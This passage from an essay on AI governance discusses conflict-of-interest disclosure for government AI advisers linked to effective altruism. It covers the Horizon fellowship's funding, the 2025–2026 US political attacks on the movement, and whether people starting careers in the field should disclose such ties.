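The usual case for disclosure is that it lets people discount advice. A minister who knows that an adviser's lab depends on donors worried about catastrophe can ask for a second opinion from someone whose lab doesn't. Disclosure also reveals connections that no single declaration would show. For example, Hogarth's declaration lists him as chair of Phasecraft, a quantum computing company. Clifford's lists shares in Phasecraft and an investment in Plural Platform, which is apparently Hogarth's fund. Both men may have given excellent advice, but Clifford, the board's vice chair, had money in the businesses of Hogarth, its chair, and nobody could easily have seen this in September 2023.

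Early disclosure also helps the adviser. By Clifford's account, the Hakluyt post was minor, and listing it in a register would probably have attracted no attention. It became a story because reporters found it and he left the fund in the same week.

The main argument against disclosure is that it invites guilt by association. In 2023, The Citizens used details that Open Philanthropy had openly disclosed in 2017 against Christiano, and Byline Times misread the published grants to Krueger's lab. People who see this may conclude that it is safer to publish nothing. But the grant pages also showed that Byline Times was wrong. A declaration should therefore include the recipient, amount, purpose and end date of the funding, because a name and a sum alone invite readers to assume the worst.

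A harder objection to answer is that requiring advisers to declare that they belong to a movement amounts to a test of belief for public office. A government that asked advisers whether they were effective altruists would find it hard to explain why it did not ask advisers on embryo research about their religion. Some people would also lie or choose not to apply. The label is a poor guide to someone's advice, since some effective altruists prioritise causes other than AI, and Christiano's and Krueger's views on extinction were already easy to find in their published work.

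Effective altruism has foundations, jobs and shared houses, so critics can fairly say it is more than a set of opinions. But advisers can declare their ties to these on the disclosure form without declaring their opinions. Someone who runs a local group or sits on a grant committee has a post to declare. Someone who has only read the books and been to a conference doesn't need to declare that, though they may be wise to mention it if a journalist asks.

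Advisers linked to the movement could also complain that critics scrutinize charitable money more than corporate money. The House of Lords report avoided this by citing, on the same page, Clarke's article and another Politico piece about tech giants funding staff in the AI debate in Congress. It treated both kinds of funding as part of the same concern about outside influence. Google's money for Bengio's institute should be declared on the same form as Open Philanthropy's for Krueger's lab. Advisers who object to unequal scrutiny should still fill in that form, and their objection is a good reason to require it of everyone.

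### A worked example

Suppose a professor joins an unpaid government board that recommends which outside groups should test new AI models. She owns shares in an AI company. Her university lab finished spending a $200,000 grant from a foundation two years ago, and she now sits, unpaid, on that foundation's grants panel. She is also an effective altruist. The table shows how the Code's duty to declare and the withdrawal rules in Clifford's terms apply to each of her four ties.

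| Tie | Do the UK rules require her to declare it? | What bias could it cause? | Which remedy fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in an AI company | Yes, as a financial interest. | She might favour lenient testers for the company, or tough ones for its rivals. | Sell at the price on the day of appointment. Until then, stay out of decisions that affect the company. |
| Past research grant | Only if it may conflict with her duties, or seem to. A pending renewal would settle the matter. | She might want to please a funder who could pay again. | Publish the amount, dates, purpose and recipient. Stand aside only if she is seeking more money. |
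| Unpaid seat at the funder | Yes, as a non-financial interest, because the funder supports groups the board may choose. | She might prefer groups whose grants she approved, or pass on what she learns in government. | Leave the panel, or withdraw whenever one of its grantees is a candidate. |
| Membership of the movement | Not for her beliefs alone. Yes, if she holds a post in an organisation that the board's work affects. | She might overrate the risks her friends worry about and overlook others. | Appoint people who disagree with her, and have outsiders challenge the board's advice. |

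Suppose the board has to choose between two groups, and the foundation funds one of them. Her shares may not matter, since neither group is the company she invested in. The unpaid seat matters most, but a register limited to financial interests would omit it.

Recusal cannot deal with the last row, because her view of which risks are serious would affect nearly every recommendation she made. A board of seven people with the same outlook could declare every interest, sell all their shares and still give one-sided advice. To address this, the House of Lords committee also recommended that DSIT build external critique and "red teaming" (having people look for flaws in a plan) into its policy work and its decisions about whom to ask for advice.

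## What the episode means for careers in AI governance

Some people who work on AI policy hide their links with effective altruism. In the Forum discussion of Clarke's article, Herbert described an event in Brussels whose host asked him not to mention that he worked for EA Netherlands, the movement's Dutch organisation. The host feared that opponents would use the connection to discredit them. Herbert wrote that many effective altruists he knew in policy felt they should keep their involvement secret, which he called "a very bad state of affairs".

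Two other participants in the thread gave second-hand accounts. One had heard that the label was "quite harmful" in EU policy circles "after the politico article", but marked this as gossip and could give no details when asked. The other had heard the same about US policy, and added that people kept some important information off the Forum because posting it would link it with the movement.

None of this shows that Clarke's article hurt anyone's career. Herbert thought the gossip was about an earlier Politico article on Brussels, from November 2022, and he gave no date for the event he attended. People who had lost a job over the label would have good reason not to say so on a public forum, and people who had no trouble would have little reason to comment. An anonymous survey of policy staff would be better evidence. Researchers could get even better evidence by sending employers matched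 applications, half of them mentioning a university effective altruism group, and comparing how many interviews each half received.

In a longer first-hand account, *Should I Be Public About Effective Altruism?*, a former civil servant describes telling only trusted people about their connection to the movement, avoiding any permanent record of it, and at times deliberately keeping their distance. This kept the writer's options open, but they came to wonder whether it was also limiting what they could achieve, and decided to support effective giving more openly. This was a modest step, because giving to charity is the least controversial thing the movement does.

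Some organisers in Brussels also used the movement's name openly. They announced an Effective Altruism Summit there for February 2026, aimed at 100 to 150 professionals in policy and international organisations, most of them new to the movement.

### The Horizon fellowship

In Washington, donors linked to effective altruism fund the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical knowledge, mostly of AI and biotechnology, and pays their salaries while they work in government offices and think tanks.

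Open Philanthropy ran the programme in-house for the first class of fellows in 2022, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon then became an independent non-profit and found other donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this (about 39 percent). Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for other donors, so the profile does not identify the original donors. Horizon says it accepts no money from governments or companies, according to fundsforNGOs, a website about grants.

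Horizon chooses the fellows but does not assign them to jobs. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the process for the 2027 class. Applicants answer written questions, give references, attend interviews and do a short paid work test. Successful applicants train part-time from January to March, then decide which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, but the offices make the offers, and most fellows receive more than one. The host office then directs the fellow's work.

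The base salary in Horizon's fellowship is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows, and at least $190,000 for a new senior grade. Junior fellows can only go to think tanks. More than 90 percent of former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government. For an engineer with no political contacts, this is a very good offer. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow it interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service.

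Politico's American reporters took a much less favourable view in October 2023. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, relayed their finding that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a prominent supporter of licensing AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would divert Congress to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately.

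The arrangement is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows non-profits to pay for such staff. But Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest. He told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress, where they might write the laws on AI. If Horizon takes no corporate money, that description is unfair to most of its fellows. Stretton makes a stronger case with his broader objection that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

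Export controls are an example. Many effective altruists want to limit sales of advanced chips to China, and the Examiner found two fellows who had worked on such limits. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

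Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the relationship with Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the start. He said that fellows and their hosts set the agenda and that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and found that some of the fellows had published essays against apocalyptic views of AI.

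These are reasonable protections against a donor giving orders. But a donor who worries about AI doesn't need to give orders if most applicants share the worry, and Horizon still decides which applicants the offices will meet. Its spending is small by Washington standards. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent non-profit, while five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. But its fellows already work inside the offices where lobbyists have to ask for meetings.

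### The American attacks of 2025 and 2026

In 2023 someone with these ties risked an awkward newspaper article. Since then the US government itself has turned against the movement.

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective-altruist billionaires. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. Sacks also cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39 percent in the United States. The polling shows that Americans are warier of AI, but not that donors' money made them warier. Matthew Adelstein, a student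 who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the risks the billionaires talk about.

By September 2026 the attacks were coming from the whole Trump administration. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that it was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, Forlini reported. In October 2023 the Defense Department was one of the places where Horizon's fellows worked.

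Criticism came from the left as well. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their wealth and power. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026), a reply in the philosopher Peter Singer's newsletter, maintained that most people who know the movement's principles support them. Forlini cited a poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, so the campaign may not be persuading the public. But the prospects of someone applying for a federal job depend on the officials doing the hiring.

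People who have never called themselves effective altruists also get the label. Scribner noted that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic, has identified as an effective altruist, although the company's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement. An employee of an organisation that Coefficient Giving funds can expect to be labelled an effective altruist too.

Better evidence of the damage should arrive soon. Applications for Horizon's 2027 class closed on 30 August, about two weeks before the campaign began, and the new fellows will look for placements in April and May. If federal agencies that used to take fellows turn them away, that will be stronger evidence of the label's harm than the comments on the Forum.

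Britain has had no comparable government campaign, and AISI has kept recruiting technical specialists. Geoffrey Irving planned to keep advising it from a non-profit that Coefficient Giving funds. The Pentagon seems very unlikely to agree to that today. People starting a career in London can't count on this lasting, though, because attitudes in Washington changed within three years.

### Whether to hide the tie

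Someone entering the field can conceal the tie, disclose it when asked, or disclose it from the start.

People have understandable reasons to conceal a tie to effective altruism, particularly in Washington, but the secret is hard to keep. Funders publish their grants, Horizon publishes a list of its fellows, and friends have to join in the concealment, as Herbert's host in Brussels asked him to. An employer who doesn't know about a tie cannot manage it, and may first hear of it from a reporter. Concealment also gives the public some real evidence for the story of a covert group. And it hurts the movement, because if everyone with an ordinary policy job keeps quiet, the only effective altruists most people will have heard of are billionaires, including one who is in prison.

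People who disclose their ties to effective altruism only when asked can avoid lying without announcing their philosophy at every job interview. This approach also suits minor connections. A recruiter who has never heard of the movement will probably read "organised a university effective altruism group" as charity work, and may think well of it. However, employers often don't know what to ask. A manager is unlikely to ask who paid for a new analyst's fellowship two years earlier, but a journalist might, and the manager should hear about it first.

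Careers advice for people entering US policy work recommends some discretion, such as being thoughtful about how they present themselves online and earning trust through good work on the office's agenda before pushing their own topics. According to the same advice, Washington depends on personal relationships, and newcomers need people who can vouch for them. This is a good reason not to conceal anything important, because a person who has vouched for someone will feel deceived if an undisclosed tie comes out later.

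Some people will lose a job by disclosing from the start, and at present the risk is greatest in the US executive branch. But nobody can then threaten to expose them, and their employer can keep them away from decisions about their funder or ask a colleague to check their work. The public benefits only if the employer publishes what it learns, so telling a manager in private is not enough for someone in a senior post.

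A new job calls for the same distinction between ties and opinions as a government disclosure form. People should tell an employer from the start who pays their salary, who has recently funded their work and what other posts they hold, even where no rules on declaring interests apply. They can keep their beliefs to themselves, provided they don't lie about them.

A new Horizon fellow in a senator's office, for example, could tell the senator in the first week that Horizon pays the fellow's salary, that Good Ventures has been Horizon's largest listed donor, and that the couple behind Good Ventures also fund many groups working on AI risk. The senator could then decide whether someone else should review the fellow's work on export controls, and would be prepared for reporters' questions. The fellow would not have to discuss future generations or the chance of human extinction.

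This approach may not work in Washington, where officials may treat the funding itself as proof that a candidate holds the belief. A candidate who expects this can apply for jobs in Congress or at a think tank instead. Denying the tie to get the job would be a mistake, because the lie, if discovered, would do far more damage than the tie.

### Depending on one funder

People can be completely open about a funder and still depend on it. On the day Herbert started the Forum discussion, another participant predicted that Open Philanthropy would become more politically controversial, and compared it to the financier George Soros. Sacks proved the prediction right two years later. When one foundation pays for much of a field, an attack on the foundation also affects the people it supports, whatever they think of its philosophy.

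Dependence on a major foundation also limits the jobs on offer. Roytburg contrasted Open Philanthropy's more technical approach, which included funding alignment research, with that of groups calling for a pause in AI development. People who want a pause may therefore have trouble finding paid work, as may people who think extinction is a fantasy and want to work on faulty welfare algorithms. The jobs may not exist because no large donor has funded the organisations that would offer them. Those who do find work have a reason to keep their disagreements quiet if their next employer is likely to rely on the same foundation.

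More donors would help, but only if they had different priorities. Ten foundations with the same priorities would protect staff if one of them withdrew, but would create much the same jobs. Companies could pay for more posts, but they would have a more direct conflict of interest, since they have to obey whatever rules the staff help to write.

Public salaries would do the most to reduce researchers' dependence on private funders. Zwetsloot himself said that fellowships were "not a long-term solution by themselves" and that government needed its own permanent expertise. A researcher on AISI's payroll can criticise Coefficient Giving without risking their salary. But ministers decide what such an institute studies, and AISI's move away from bias in 2025 hurt the prospects of anyone who had hoped to work on it there. A government can also turn against a whole field, as the US government has,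 and researchers may then need private money to continue.

Most people starting out can't change who funds the field, but they can ask a prospective employer how much of its budget comes from its largest funder and whether anyone on staff has publicly disagreed with that funder.
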